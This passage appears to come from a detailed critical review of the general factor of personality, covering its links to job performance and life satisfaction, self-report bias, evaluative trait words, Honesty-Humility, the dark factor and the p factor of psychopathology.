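*The general factor of personality and job performance* (Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .34 between the GFP and various measures of performance, higher than for any of the Big Five. *Personality, personnel selection and job performance* (van der Linden, Pelt and colleagues) gives more detailed figures from an earlier version of this work. The table shows the correlations corrected for unreliability and restricted samples,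 with the observed correlations in brackets.

| Measure of performance | GFP | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | .31 (.16) | .27 (.12) |
| Supervisors' ratings | .33 (.19) | .31 (.15) |
| Objective results, such as a salesperson's profits | .28 (.14) | .23 (.10) |

The objective results are the strongest evidence here that the GFP contains more than self-flattery. Its lead over conscientiousness is less secure, because the figures for the GFP are correlations with an unobserved factor, not with a score that an employer could calculate. The corrected correlations of the five traits with overall performance are .27, .15, .13, .13 and .07, and the traits correlate with one another at .31 on average. The total of the five scores would therefore correlate with performance at

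(.27 + .15 + .13 + .13 + .07) ÷ √(5 + 20 × .31) = .22

Even the best possible weighting of the five traits correlates only .28 with job performance. An employer would do better to use conscientiousness alone than the total score. The estimated general factor was also a weaker predictor than conscientiousness in some jobs. Among police officers, its corrected correlation with performance was .13, compared with .26 for conscientiousness.

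Pelt and colleagues also found that controlling for social desirability did not change the relation between the GFP and job performance. But controlling for a scale lowers a correlation only if the scale is related to both variables. If social desirability scales are unrelated to job performance, the result would be the same whether or not flattering self-descriptions contribute to the GFP.

In *Predicting Sales Performance Criteria With Personality Measures*, Sitser, van der Linden and Born (2013) studied about 400 sales employees of a multinational insurance company. The employees rated their own personalities. Their managers rated their performance and reported how many new customers each employee had won in a year.

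| Self-rating | Managers' ratings | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| GFP | .20 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .12 |
| Openness | .10 | .28 |
| Extraversion | .13 | .19 |
| Emotional stability | .13 | .16 |
| Agreeableness | .14 | −.02 |

Sitser and colleagues recommend the GFP for selecting sales staff because they consider it the only valid predictor of both managers' ratings and new customers won. But extraversion and emotional stability also correlated significantly with both outcomes, as did a narrow scale of proactivity (.25 and .17). The GFP explained 4% of the variance in each outcome, while the five traits entered separately explained 7% of the variance in ratings and 10% in new customers. Using a single score also loses a useful distinction, since managers gave the best ratings to conscientious employees, while open employees won the most new customers.

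GFP scores are also related to outcomes outside the questionnaire. *General factors of personality in six datasets and a criterion-related validity study* (Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and colleagues, 2011) reports that the GFP was related to dropping out of military training in the Netherlands. *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) is associated with higher salary* (Van der Linden, Dunkel and Dutton, 2023) reports that high scorers among 1,267 employees earned more and were more likely to hold a leadership position.

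### Outcomes that people rate themselves

When the same person rates both their personality and the outcome, the two can correlate without any real connection. Suppose that the GFP score loads .4 on a tendency to see oneself favourably, and that a rating of one's own life satisfaction loads .5 on the same tendency. If nothing else links them, they correlate at

.4 × .5 = .20

Psychologists call this the common-source problem. A larger sample does not solve it. With 10,000 people, the standard error of this correlation would be about .01, so the result would be highly significant and would replicate, but the bias would still produce all of it. If someone without that bias rated the outcome, the second loading would be zero, and so would the correlation.

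Most of the evidence on happiness has this problem. Musek found correlations of .47 to .50 between the GFP and life satisfaction in three Slovenian samples, and a later study of two groups of students found .31 and .48. Kanazawa's *More personalient people are happier* (2025) used much larger samples. "Personalient" is his word for people high on the GFP. One sample came from the National Child Development Study, which has followed everyone born in Great Britain in one week of March 1958. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 at ages 33, 42, 47 and 51, and rated their personality once, at 51.

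Kanazawa found that, after controlling for intelligence, sex, education and earnings, a one-standard-deviation increase in the GFP multiplied the odds of being in a higher satisfaction category by 1.31 at age 33, 1.36 at 42, 1.44 at 47 and 1.62 at 51. *Personalient individuals are happier due to smoother social relations* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports similar findings from an American study that followed more than 20,000 people from adolescence and measured their personality at 29.

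The rising British figures might mean that the benefits of good relationships build up over a lifetime. But the link also grows stronger as the two sets of answers come closer together in time, and it is strongest at 51, when people gave both. Someone who felt cheerful at that age may have described both their life and their character more favourably. Three of the four results are not predictions, because the personality test came four to 18 years after the outcome. Kanazawa calls the single measurement of personality a major shortcoming.

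He also tested whether genes that affect both personality and happiness could explain the link. He reasoned that their effect should be constant, so the GFP should no longer be related to happiness after controlling for earlier happiness. The relation remained in both countries, and he concluded that it comes from smoother everyday dealings with people. However, the test works only if a single rating captures a person's lasting level of happiness perfectly. Suppose that an unchanging outlook on life has a loading of .5 on the GFP and .7 on each rating of satisfaction. The GFP then correlates with every satisfaction rating at .35, and any two satisfaction ratings correlate at .49. Holding the earlier rating constant leaves

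(.35 − .35 × .49) ÷ √((1 − .35²) × (1 − .49²)) = .22

The relation would therefore remain even if the outlook were entirely genetic, or were nothing more than a habit of giving favourable answers.

The GFP also correlated at .13 to .24 with how often the British participants saw or contacted friends at age 51. This fits Kanazawa's explanation, and people are less likely to inflate a count of visits than a rating of their character. But extraversion had the highest loading on the GFP in this sample, and outgoing people would see more of their friends whether or not a general factor existed.

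A study of learning has the same weakness. Wu (2024), in *Beyond metacognition*, reanalysed questionnaires from 985 pupils in Guangzhou, China. The GFP correlated at .61 with self-rated learning adaptation (motivation, study habits and satisfaction with learning). Metacognition, the awareness and control of one's own thinking, seemed to affect adaptation mostly through the GFP, so Wu concluded that the GFP is the root cause of good adaptation. But a model with the causal order reversed fitted equally well, so the data cannot show which comes first. Wu acknowledges that using self-reports for every variable may have inflated the correlations.

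The correlations are generally much smaller when the outcome data come from someone other than the person tested. This table gives uncorrected correlations for job performance.

| Outcome | Who supplied it | Correlation with the GFP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning adaptation | The pupil | .61 |
| Life satisfaction | The person | .31 to .50 |
| Job performance | Supervisors | .19 |
| Job performance | Objective results | .14 |
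| New customers | Managers, from sales results | .20 |

This does not prove that the difference is all bias, because only the person knows how satisfied they are, whereas sales also depend on luck, prices and the territory. Having an acquaintance rate the person as well can reduce the problem. In *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024) combined self-ratings with ratings by informants, using data from 20,886 Estonian speakers and two smaller samples, in Russian and English. According to the Beautiful Minds Newsletter, personality predicted life satisfaction with an accuracy of .79 to .91 after the researchers controlled for random error and the bias of any single method. Personality and satisfaction are therefore closely related even when more than one person does the rating. But the prediction used 136 separate items, so it does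 not show that a general factor is responsible.

### A favourable self-view and college grades

A good opinion of oneself may also be a real characteristic that affects behavior. A confident student may ask more questions, and a confident salesperson may make more calls. If so, the part of the GFP that critics call bias would predict outcomes that other people measure.

Testing whether the general factor predicts anything beyond the five traits requires separating it from them. Scale scores do not allow this, because a general factor score is usually a weighted sum of the five trait scores and so cannot add anything to a prediction that already includes all five. A bifactor model of the items can separate them.

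Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of evaluative factors from Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires*, fitted such models to the answers of three groups of American students (1,377, 763 and 916 people). They called the general factor "evaluation" and added a factor for acquiescence. The evaluation factor correlated at .20, .15 and .20 with the students' average grades, which came from official college records. It still predicted grades after the researchers controlled for the separate traits. This is good evidence that the general factor in self-ratings reflects more than how people fill in questionnaires.

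It is less clear what that information is. Biderman and colleagues think the factor measures how positively people feel, because it correlated at .52 to .79 with self-esteem. But in a meta-analysis they cite, self-esteem correlated with grades at only .09. The factor also correlated most strongly with self-esteem in the group where it predicted grades least well. Conscientiousness is a better explanation. The last column below shows what the factor's correlation with grades would be if it were related to grades only through its overlap with the conscientiousness scale.

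| Questionnaire | Evaluation and conscientiousness scale | Conscientiousness scale and grades | Evaluation and grades | Expected from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-FFI-3 (Big Five) | .71 | .23 | .20 | .16 |
| HEXACO, 60 items | .42 | .28 | .15 | .12 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | .74 | .25 | .20 | .19 |

The overlap accounts for most of the correlation in every group. Biderman and colleagues warn that a general factor can absorb much of a single trait without the analyst noticing. Overall prediction also hardly improved. The ordinary scales together correlated with grades at .25, .28 and .26 in the three groups, and the factors from the bifactor model correlated at .27 in all three. The model mainly moved some of the predictive power from conscientiousness to evaluation.

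Good grades may also have led students to describe themselves more favourably. The grades were cumulative up to the end of the semester in which the students answered the questionnaire, so many already knew how well they were doing.

The evidence on job performance is mixed. In the studies of neutral wording, people with a stronger evaluative factor received better ratings from their superiors even after controlling for the Big Five. But Oh, Wang and Mount (2010), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, found that observers' ratings of a trait improved the prediction of job performance beyond self-ratings, while self-ratings did not improve it beyond observers' ratings. If a private good opinion of oneself made people work better, self-ratings should have improved the prediction. Self-confidence that colleagues can see could still help, and self-ratings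 might not reveal this because observers' ratings would already reflect it.

### Five weak predictors in one total

A total of several valid predictors will usually predict something, whether or not they have a common cause. Suppose that the five traits are completely unrelated and that each correlates at .10 with income. Their total then correlates with income at

(5 × .10) ÷ √5 = .22

*Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* reports that the Big Five together correlated at .20 with income and .23 with educational attainment, although all but one of the individual correlations were below .10. If five traits each correlated at .10 with income and were unrelated to one another, their total would correlate with income at about .22. If the traits correlated with one another at .23, as the Big Five do in the largest meta-analysis, the total would correlate with income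 at only .16, because the traits would partly repeat the same information. This overlap also makes single traits look more important than they are. Replication Index's *Personality and Subjective Well-Being* (2022) gives correlations with life satisfaction of about .3 for conscientiousness, .2 for agreeableness and .1 for openness, and warns against reading them as separate effects for this reason.

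Proponents also point out that the Big Five lose most of their predictive power once the GFP is held constant. In the analysis that van der Linden and colleagues describe, the GFP explained 10.2% of the variance in job performance, and adding the Big Five raised this by only 2.4 percentage points. With the GFP held constant, the correlation between emotional stability and performance fell from .15 to −.01. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the GFP may account for much of what the separate traits predict.

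Five unrelated traits would give a similar result. In the example above, each trait correlates at 1 ÷ √5 = .447 with the total. Holding the total constant reduces the trait's correlation with income to zero, because

.10 − .447 × .224 = 0

Among people with the same total score, anyone who is higher on one trait must be lower on the others, and the others predict income equally well. A trait's link to income would therefore drop once the total is held constant whether or not a general trait exists, so the drop cannot show that a general trait predicts income.

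*Hierarchical Representations of the Five-Factor Model of Personality in Predicting Job Performance* (Judge, Rodell and colleagues, 2013) addresses a similar problem one level down, comparing the Big Five with their narrower facets as predictors of performance. Across 1,176 correlations from 410 samples, the facets were particularly important. The paper treats each broad trait mainly as a composite of its facets, partly because removing a facet changes what the trait is. The general factor can likewise be a useful composite without causing the traits that go into it.

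Comparing how well each of the five traits predicts outcomes is a better test of a single cause. If the traits predicted an outcome only through the general factor, each trait's correlation with the outcome would equal its loading on the factor multiplied by the factor's correlation with the outcome. Conscientiousness and emotional stability have almost the same loadings in the largest meta-analysis (.54 and .52), so they should predict job performance about equally well, but their observed correlations with it are .12 and .06. Agreeableness has a higher loading than openness (.49 and .36), so it should predict leadership better, but its correlation is .06, compared with .16 for openness.

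Most defenders of the general factor accept that each of the five traits also has effects of its own. But then the predictions fit five traits that merely correlate as well as they fit a general trait plus five specific ones. Validity shows that the scores contain information about people's lives, but it cannot show that the information comes from a single cause.

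## Words of pure evaluation and the separate trait of Honesty-Humility

Every test so far has assumed the Big Five. But psychologists derived those five traits from lists of words that describe people, and most first removed words that only praise or condemn, such as "excellent" and "evil". If the GFP is a dimension running from good to bad, the removed words should measure it better than any others.

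### From a dictionary to a set of traits

The lexical method starts from the assumption that a language will have words for the differences between people that matter most to its speakers. Researchers search a dictionary for words that describe people, shorten the list, ask several hundred people to rate themselves or an acquaintance on each word, and factor-analyze the correlations among the words.

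Shortening the list takes the most judgment. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found nearly 18,000 English words for people and sorted them into stable traits ("rebellious"), temporary states ("sad"), social evaluations ("admirable") and a remainder that included abilities and looks. They considered evaluations less relevant to personality, because a word like "admirable" describes a person's effect on others. Most later researchers agreed. In *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, Saucier (1997) reviewed six studies, in Dutch, Italian, Hungarian, German, Czech and English, that left out most evaluations and states. All six found roughly the Big Five, although the fifth trait varied and in Italian was mainly unconventionality.

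Researchers who exclude evaluative words worry that words like "awful" and "outstanding" will produce factors that reflect how people respond to extreme wording. Saucier (2008), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, replies that people can see qualities like wickedness in someone's behavior, and that researchers should find out what such words predict before discarding them.

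Evaluative words are also hard to separate from descriptive ones. For his 1997 study, Saucier chose the 500 most familiar English adjectives for people, and 15 graduate students sorted them into categories. Most of the students classed 183 words as social evaluations, but only 89 as dispositions. The students put the standard adjectives for agreeableness, such as "kind", in the evaluation category more often than in the disposition category. A researcher who removed every evaluative word would therefore lose much of agreeableness, one of the Big Five traits.

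### Studies that admitted "evil" and "excellent"

Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller did the first study of this kind in 1987. They chose pages at random from each part of a dictionary and took the first adjective on each page that fitted the phrases "tends to be" or "is often". They kept evaluative words and words for temporary states, and 585 students rated themselves on the resulting 400 words. Tellegen and Waller preferred a seven-factor solution. Five of the factors resembled the Big Five, with conventionality in place of low openness. They called the other two Positive Valence ("important", "outstanding") and Negative Valence ("evil", "vicious").

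Saucier compared the results of two studies that repeated the method in other languages. In Spanish, Benet-Martínez and Waller found a factor that correlated well with American Positive Valence, but the correlation for Negative Valence was only .47. In Hebrew, Almagor, Tellegen and Waller reported both factors, but Saucier thinks their Positive Valence was really intellect. The Hebrew Negative Valence ran from virtues to vices, as a single good–bad dimension would, while the English and Spanish versions had only vices.

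Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers chose the words. Familiar English words for describing people cluster on a few dictionary pages, under prefixes such as "un-" and "self-". Taking one word per page misses many of these and includes rare ones such as "rhadamanthine" (sternly just).

*The Big Seven Factor Model of Personality Description* reports better agreement. In that study, 569 Americans answered a questionnaire based on the seven factors and 435 Spaniards answered a translation. The Spanish answers largely reproduced the American structure, but this is an easier test because the items already represent the seven factors. The differences between the countries are more interesting for the GFP. Spaniards seemed to view introversion as negative and unconventionality as positive, so which end of a trait counts as "good" depends partly on who is judging.

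Saucier's 1997 study shows more directly how the choice of words affects the factors. He collected self-ratings from 700 adults and 201 ratings of acquaintances, then analysed four selections from the same 500 words. The table gives his estimates of how well solutions with three, five and seven factors replicated, where 1 means perfect replication.

| Words included | Three factors | Five factors | Seven factors |
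|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions, broadly defined (252) | .77 | .68 | .60 |
| Dispositions and states (239) | .77 | .72 | .63 |
| All except physical appearance (455) | .75 | .69 | .69 |
| All (500) | .80 | .68 | .72 |

Seven factors replicated less well than five in the narrow selections of words, but at least as well in the wide ones. The differences are modest, though, and three factors resembling extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness replicated best in every selection. These three were also nearly identical whichever words Saucier included, so evaluative words mainly change which factors appear after the largest ones.

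The two extra factors only partly matched those of Tellegen and Waller. One was attractiveness ("beautiful", "charming"). The other resembled Negative Valence, led by "evil", "good-for-nothing", "insane", "terrible" and "corrupt". Positive Valence did not appear as a factor. Of 14 words that earlier studies had linked to it, nine, including "excellent" and "outstanding", fell on the intellect factor, with "average" and "ordinary" at the opposite end. The other five, including "admirable" and "powerful", fell on the attractiveness factor. People who call themselves excellent therefore seem to mean that they are clever or appealing rather than good in every way.

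### Traits, self-esteem or rare words

The case for counting the valence factors as traits is that people constantly judge one another in these terms. Benet-Martínez and Waller (2002), in *From adorable to worthless*, call judgments such as "exceptional", "odd" and "vile" integral to how people see themselves and others. McCrae and Costa (1995), in *Positive and negative valence within the five-factor model*, report Tellegen and Waller's argument that such words carry important information about personality. But a judgment can be common and important without describing a trait. Someone who describes themselves as "outstanding" and "important" may simply have high self-esteem, which fits the link Anusic and colleagues found between self-esteem and the halo in self-ratings.

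Self-esteem would also explain the single factor that Saucier obtained from all 500 words. He found much the same first component in every selection of words, in both self-ratings and ratings of acquaintances. This consistency favours a GFP, but the words with the highest loadings were "positive", "confident", "cheerful" and "optimistic" at one end and "insecure", "negative", "moody" and "selfish" at the other. Apart from "selfish", these words describe mood and self-assurance more than character.

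Negative Valence is harder to explain as self-esteem. If it were low self-esteem, or a general readiness to accept criticism, all unflattering words should load on it. But "depressed", "negative", "stingy", "careless" and "clumsy" hardly loaded on it, while "homeless" and "blind", which are not insults, did. Like "evil", these are words that very few people apply to themselves. The 20 words with the most lopsided distributions of self-ratings all loaded at least .30 on this factor.

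The way Saucier prepared the data could also have contributed. He ipsatized the answers, as DeYoung and colleagues did, and also divided them by each person's standard deviation. Suppose that two people both mark 1 out of 7 for every vile word, and that both have an average of 4. If their standard deviations are 1.5 and 2, the adjusted scores are

(1 − 4) ÷ 1.5 = −2.0 and (1 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1.5

The two people agree completely that the vile words do not apply to them, but their adjusted scores differ by .5 on every vile word. Across many people, such differences make the vile words correlate with one another. This may be why the factor disappeared when Saucier analysed the unadjusted self-ratings. The factor did appear in the unadjusted ratings of acquaintances, so the adjustment cannot be the whole explanation.

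### Why two valence factors are awkward for a general factor

If self-ratings fell on a single good–bad dimension, people who reject "evil" should accept "excellent". With two separate factors, many people reject both words, describing themselves as decent but ordinary, and a few accept both. If Positive and Negative Valence are real and independent, there is no single scale of goodness for a GFP to measure.

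Rare words can, however, produce two factors from one dimension. Suppose that a good–bad dimension does underlie all these words, that the top 50% of people accept "excellent", and that only the bottom 2% accept "evil" and "corrupt". Everyone who accepts "evil" then accepts "corrupt", so these two words correlate at 1. Nobody who accepts "evil" accepts "excellent", but the correlation between them is only

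−(.02 × .50) ÷ √(.02 × .98 × .50 × .50) = −.14

Factor analysis would put "evil" and "corrupt" on one factor and "excellent" on another, even though a single dimension produced all the answers. The separation of Positive and Negative Valence is therefore weaker evidence against a GFP than it first appears. It doesn't support a GFP either, because the most evaluative words should have shown a good–bad dimension most clearly, and they mostly did not form one.

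### A general factor of words

Researchers can also study trait words without using people's ratings. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, did this with DeBERTa, a language model trained on books, Wikipedia and web pages. They put each of 435 trait words into a sentence about how close friends describe someone's personality, with two blanks beside the trait word. The model represents what might fill the blanks as a list of 1,024 numbers. Words that fit similar descriptions get similar lists, so they could correlate the lists for "kind" and "generous" just as they would correlate people's ratings on the two words.

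They compared the result with 899 ratings on the same words that Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg had published. Of these, 507 were self-ratings and 392 were ratings by peers. Three quarters of the correlations between words had the same sign in both sets. The first three factors matched fairly well, with congruence coefficients of .89, .79 and .79, and resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Neuroticism and openness hardly appeared in the language model.

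The words that loaded most strongly on its first factor were "amiable" (.83), "sincere" (.81), "generous" (.80), "genial" (.78), "kind" (.78) and "intelligent" (.77). Intelligence and kindness are quite different qualities, but both are compliments. "Strict" (−.25) and "exacting" (−.29), which suggest discipline but not praise, loaded slightly toward the negative end. Pettersson and colleagues found the same separation between what a word describes and whether it flatters when they asked people to rate themselves on matched sets of adjectives.

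In *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025), van der Linden and colleagues used language models to look specifically for a general factor in three sets of trait words from classic lexical studies. They found one that ran from socially undesirable to socially desirable traits. It correlated at .86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's human ratings, and the result held with different prompts and statistical methods. A language model has no sample of people to compare, so the agreement must concern the words. Those at the desirable end of the factor in text are mostly the ones at the desirable end in ratings.

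This is strong evidence for a general factor in the meanings of trait words, but much weaker evidence for one in people. A writer may call a neighbour kind and intelligent because she is both, because the writer likes her, or because compliments tend to come in pairs. Any of these would make the two words appear together in text, and training on billions of sentences does not separate the three causes. Defenders of the GFP can argue that the words go together because the qualities do, as the lexical method assumes. But a rater who relied on word meanings and paid little attention to the person would produce the same factor. Cutler and Condon conclude that people's ratings largely reflect relations among the words.

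The ratings do not simply reproduce word meanings, though. Ignoring sign, the correlations between words averaged .25 in the language model and .09 in the ratings. Cutler and Condon attribute the difference to noise in people's answers, but some of it may be information about individuals, such as the fact that many intelligent people are unkind.

Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, tested how useful a good–bad dimension is for describing real conversations. They grouped 2,818 trait words by similarity of meaning, and the tightest group consisted of insults such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unintelligent". They also counted the trait words in a million Reddit comments. One negative group accounted for more than 83% of the trait words in most of the communities, so it could not distinguish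 them. Fifty words chosen to represent the Big Five did better. For example, words about conscientiousness were most common in a community about attention deficit disorder, and words about neuroticism in one about marriage. Bouguettaya and Stuart suggest that the broad evaluative groups may reflect the GFP, which would mean that the factor dominates the vocabulary but is of little use for distinguishing speakers or topics.

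Narrower dimensions also appear when researchers use language models to simulate people. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), which recreated a lexical study with simulated people, one of five factors was dishonesty. Its strongest words were "deceptive", "manipulative" and "sly", with loadings of .87 to .88, and it was separate from the factors for introversion and assertiveness. (How a model's own good and bad behaviour is organized is a different question from how it relates words.)

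### Honesty-Humility

Dishonesty has a similar position in studies of real people. In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared lexical studies in seven languages, including Korean, Hungarian and French, and found that the six-factor solutions were much the same in each. Five factors were related to the Big Five, and the sixth was Honesty-Humility. Ashton and Lee named their model HEXACO, after Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness.

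People high in Honesty-Humility are sincere and fair, care little about luxury or status, and do not think they deserve special treatment. People low in it flatter others to get what they want, bend rules for profit and feel entitled to more than their share. The other traits also change somewhat. HEXACO Agreeableness is mainly about patience versus anger, while Emotionality combines anxiety with sentimentality, so neither end of it is obviously good.

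Honesty-Humility, the sixth factor, is related to the dispute about evaluative words. Saucier examined eight lexical studies in seven languages that included such words, and none reproduced the Big Five. In one model based on these studies, two factors, concern for others and Negative Valence, replace Honesty-Humility. "Corrupt" was among the strongest Negative Valence words in his 1997 study, so some apparent insults may be about dishonesty. Saucier concluded that six factors recur across these studies, and that measures of them improved prediction of important outcomes beyond the Big Five.

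Critics doubt that Honesty-Humility is separate from agreeableness. Ashton and Lee reported a correlation of only .26 between their Honesty-Humility scale and a short Big Five scale of agreeableness, so the two scales share about 7% of their variance. Replication Index's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020) objects that correlations between scales depend on which items they contain and may differ from the correlation between the traits. The objection is fair, but correcting for random error alone would raise the correlation only to .33 if both scales had a reliability of .80 (.26 ÷ .80).

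Honesty-Humility fits poorly into a general factor. It tends to correlate modestly with Agreeableness and hardly at all with Extraversion, one of the traits that GFP proponents link most closely to social effectiveness. *Phenotypic and Genetic Relations Between the HEXACO Dimensions and Trait Emotional Intelligence* reports that trait emotional intelligence correlated most strongly with Extraversion and least with Honesty-Humility. If trait emotional intelligence is virtually the same as the GFP, as van der Linden and colleagues think, then the GFP covers honesty less than it covers the other HEXACO traits.

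### Looking for a general factor in the HEXACO

In *No evidence for a General Factor of Personality* (2011), De Vries tested whether different questionnaires yield the same GFP. In two samples, the HEXACO had either no general factor or one that was uncorrelated with the general factors from Big Five questionnaires, depending on the type of analysis. De Vries concluded that the GFP may be a product of the questionnaire.

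The uncorrelated factors are the more damaging result. If one characteristic raises all the desirable traits, the same people should score high on it whichever questionnaire they fill in. Two unrelated "general" factors cannot both be that characteristic.

Van der Linden and colleagues maintain that the traits correlate whichever model psychologists prefer. They also criticize the argument by Ashton and colleagues that overlap among narrower traits produces these correlations. They point out that removing the overlap removes the correlations without explaining them, and that the Big Five would also disappear if researchers first removed the correlations among the items. This answers the overlap argument well, but it does not explain why two general factors from the same people should be unrelated.

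People can describe themselves more or less favourably on the HEXACO too. Biderman and colleagues extracted from it an evaluation factor that predicted college grades, and Anglim and colleagues found one on which job applicants scored much higher. These factors come from individual items, whereas de Vries asked whether the general factor was the same one that Big Five questionnaires yield.

### Cheating when nobody can check

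Honesty is unusual among traits because researchers can test it with money. In a typical experiment, each participant rolls a die in private and wins a prize for reporting a particular number. The experimenter never sees the roll, so no individual can be caught, but the proportion of winners in a group shows how many lied. An honest group should report a win one time in six. If half the group reports one, the share of would-be losers who lied is

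(.50 − .167) ÷ (1 − .167) = .40

Researchers can then compare this share among people with high and low scores on a trait. *Who lies?* (Daniel Heck and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 experiments of this general kind, with 5,002 participants. People higher in Honesty-Humility cheated considerably less. Of the other HEXACO and Big Five traits, only Big Five agreeableness was related to cheating, and it no longer helped predict cheating once the analysis included Honesty-Humility.

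This evidence counts against the idea that people's answers about their honesty are just self-flattery, because those who claimed to be honest cheated less. It also counts against the idea that the GFP measures good character. If it did, conscientiousness and emotional stability should also have predicted honest behaviour, because they have the highest loadings on the GFP in the largest meta-analysis. Some proponents already accept that a high GFP score need not mean a good personality, but then "good" and "difficult" are misleading names for its two ends.

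### The dark factor

In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed a general factor of bad character. They argued that traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, spitefulness and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people) share a "dark factor". They define it as a tendency to pursue one's own advantage while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

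The dark factor overlaps heavily with low Honesty-Humility, since both are about gaining at other people's expense, but it gives more weight to malice and self-justification. It also shares some of the GFP's problems. Nearly every item on a questionnaire about dark traits is unflattering, so people who readily admit to faults will score high on all these traits. The dark factor's advantage is that its definition specifies the behaviour it should predict, which experiments on cheating and selfishness can test.

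The dark factor only partly overlaps with the low end of the GFP. *General Factor of Personality and Its Relationship with the Dark Triad* (Jug, 2022) reports the results of questionnaires given to 249 Slovenians aged 15 to 19. The GFP correlated negatively with Machiavellianism and psychopathy, as it should if high scorers are considerate. But Jug also cites Kowalski and colleagues, who found that narcissism was not significantly related to the GFP, and Petrides and colleagues, who found that narcissism correlated positively with emotional intelligence. Narcissists harm others, but many are also confident and outgoing, which raises their GFP scores.

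Jug's analysis of social intelligence points to the same conclusion. The GFP predicted all three parts of it: understanding other people, social skills and awareness of social situations. With the GFP and the dark traits in the same analysis, Machiavellianism also predicted better understanding of others and better social skills. The teenagers rated themselves, and manipulative people may overestimate how well they read others. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that social effectiveness and goodwill are one trait.

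Consider an imaginary estate agent called Nora. She remembers clients' names, answers every message the same day, keeps perfect files and stays calm when a sale falls through. She also hides a damp report from a buyer, tells a seller about a rival offer that does not exist and claims a colleague's commission. Suppose that she is one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness, extraversion and emotional stability, half a standard deviation above on openness and average on agreeableness, because she is charming but gives little away. If the traits correlate at .23, her total on the Big Five is

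(1 + 1 + 1 + .5 + 0) ÷ √(5 + 20 × .23) = 1.13

standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 87% of people. Her clients would probably rate her highly too, at least until the damp came through. Adding Honesty-Humility as a sixth trait, with a score two standard deviations below average, would lower her total to about .43, assuming an average correlation of .20. She would still score higher than two thirds of people.

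## The general factor of psychopathology and its parallel dispute

Clinical psychologists have a dispute much like the one about personality. About half of the people who meet the criteria for one psychiatric disorder also meet the criteria for another, and even very different problems, such as depression and drug dependence, tend to occur together. Some researchers infer a general factor from these correlations and call it the *p* factor, or *p*. Their critics raise many of the same objections as critics of the GFP, but the evidence on *p* includes diagnoses and court records as well as questionnaires.

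### From separate disorders to one factor

In the 1990s Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues analysed ten common disorders in the Dunedin Study, which has followed about 1,000 people born in one New Zealand city in the early 1970s. The disorders formed two correlated factors, internalizing (such as depression and anxiety) and externalizing (such as conduct disorder and dependence on drugs or alcohol). The researchers also tested a single factor and rejected it.

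Benjamin Lahey and colleagues revived the idea in 2012. They fitted a bifactor model to 11 disorders in a representative sample of adults. In this model, each disorder loads on a general factor and on a narrower one, and the model fitted well. Caspi's group had meanwhile added a third factor for psychotic symptoms, called thought disorder, and had failed to get a higher-order model to work, so they tried a bifactor model too. *The p Factor* (2014) reports the result and covers 20 years of the participants' lives, from adolescence to midlife. One general dimension explained the disorders better than the three factors did. People with higher *p* scores had more impaired lives, more mental illness in their families, worse childhoods and signs of poorer brain function early in life.

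Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023), in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, later compared several models in a British study of twins. Interviewers asked 2,066 people aged 18 about their symptoms, which the researchers combined into 12 scales. All the scales correlated positively, and the average correlation was .23, the same as the average among the Big Five in the largest meta-analysis. The table gives a fit index on which 1 is perfect, and the average loading on *p* of each group of symptoms. (For the higher-order model, the loadings are products of the average loadings along the path.)

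| Model | Fit | Externalizing | Internalizing | Thought disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order | .92 | .34 | .50 | .49 |
| Bifactor, unrelated narrower factors | .94 | .34 | .53 | .46 |
| Bifactor, correlated narrower factors | .97 | .52 | .35 | .29 |

In the first two models, *p* explains about 19% of the variance in a typical symptom scale. Revelle and Wilt's comparison gave 16% for the general factor of personality (GFP) and 33% for *g*, so *p* is closer in strength to the GFP than to *g*.

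Caspi and colleagues concluded that *p* is much the same however researchers model it. In every version, its heritability was about 50%, and it had similar relations to childhood IQ, maltreatment and family history. But in the best-fitting model, *p* mainly reflected externalizing problems, whereas in the others it mainly reflected internalizing and psychotic ones. The *p* scores from the models they tried correlated at .69 to .99. At .69, two versions share less than half their variance, so some people would rank quite differently on the two.

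### What *p* might be

Caspi and Moffitt (2018), in *All for One and One for All*, describe *p* as a person's liability to mental disorder and the severity of their symptoms, with disordered thought at the extreme. The review *The General Factor of Psychopathology* (2020) argues that no such psychological interpretation covers the full range of symptoms and that *p* is most plausibly an index of impairment, meaning how badly a person's problems disrupt their life. Others identify *p* with negative emotionality, which is close to neuroticism, or with impulsive reactions to emotion.

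Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro (2023), in *Defining the p-factor*, tested these explanations, along with low cognitive ability, in one sample of 1,833 adults. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred the meaning of *p* from whichever disorders loaded highest on it, and these differed from study to study. Erik Pettersson counts the 2023 paper among the studies that favour impulsivity. *The Structure of Psychopathology in Adolescence* gives less reason to choose one explanation over the others, since in its sample of 2,144, *p* at 16 was related to impulsivity, neuroticism, low agreeableness and low non-verbal IQ at 14.

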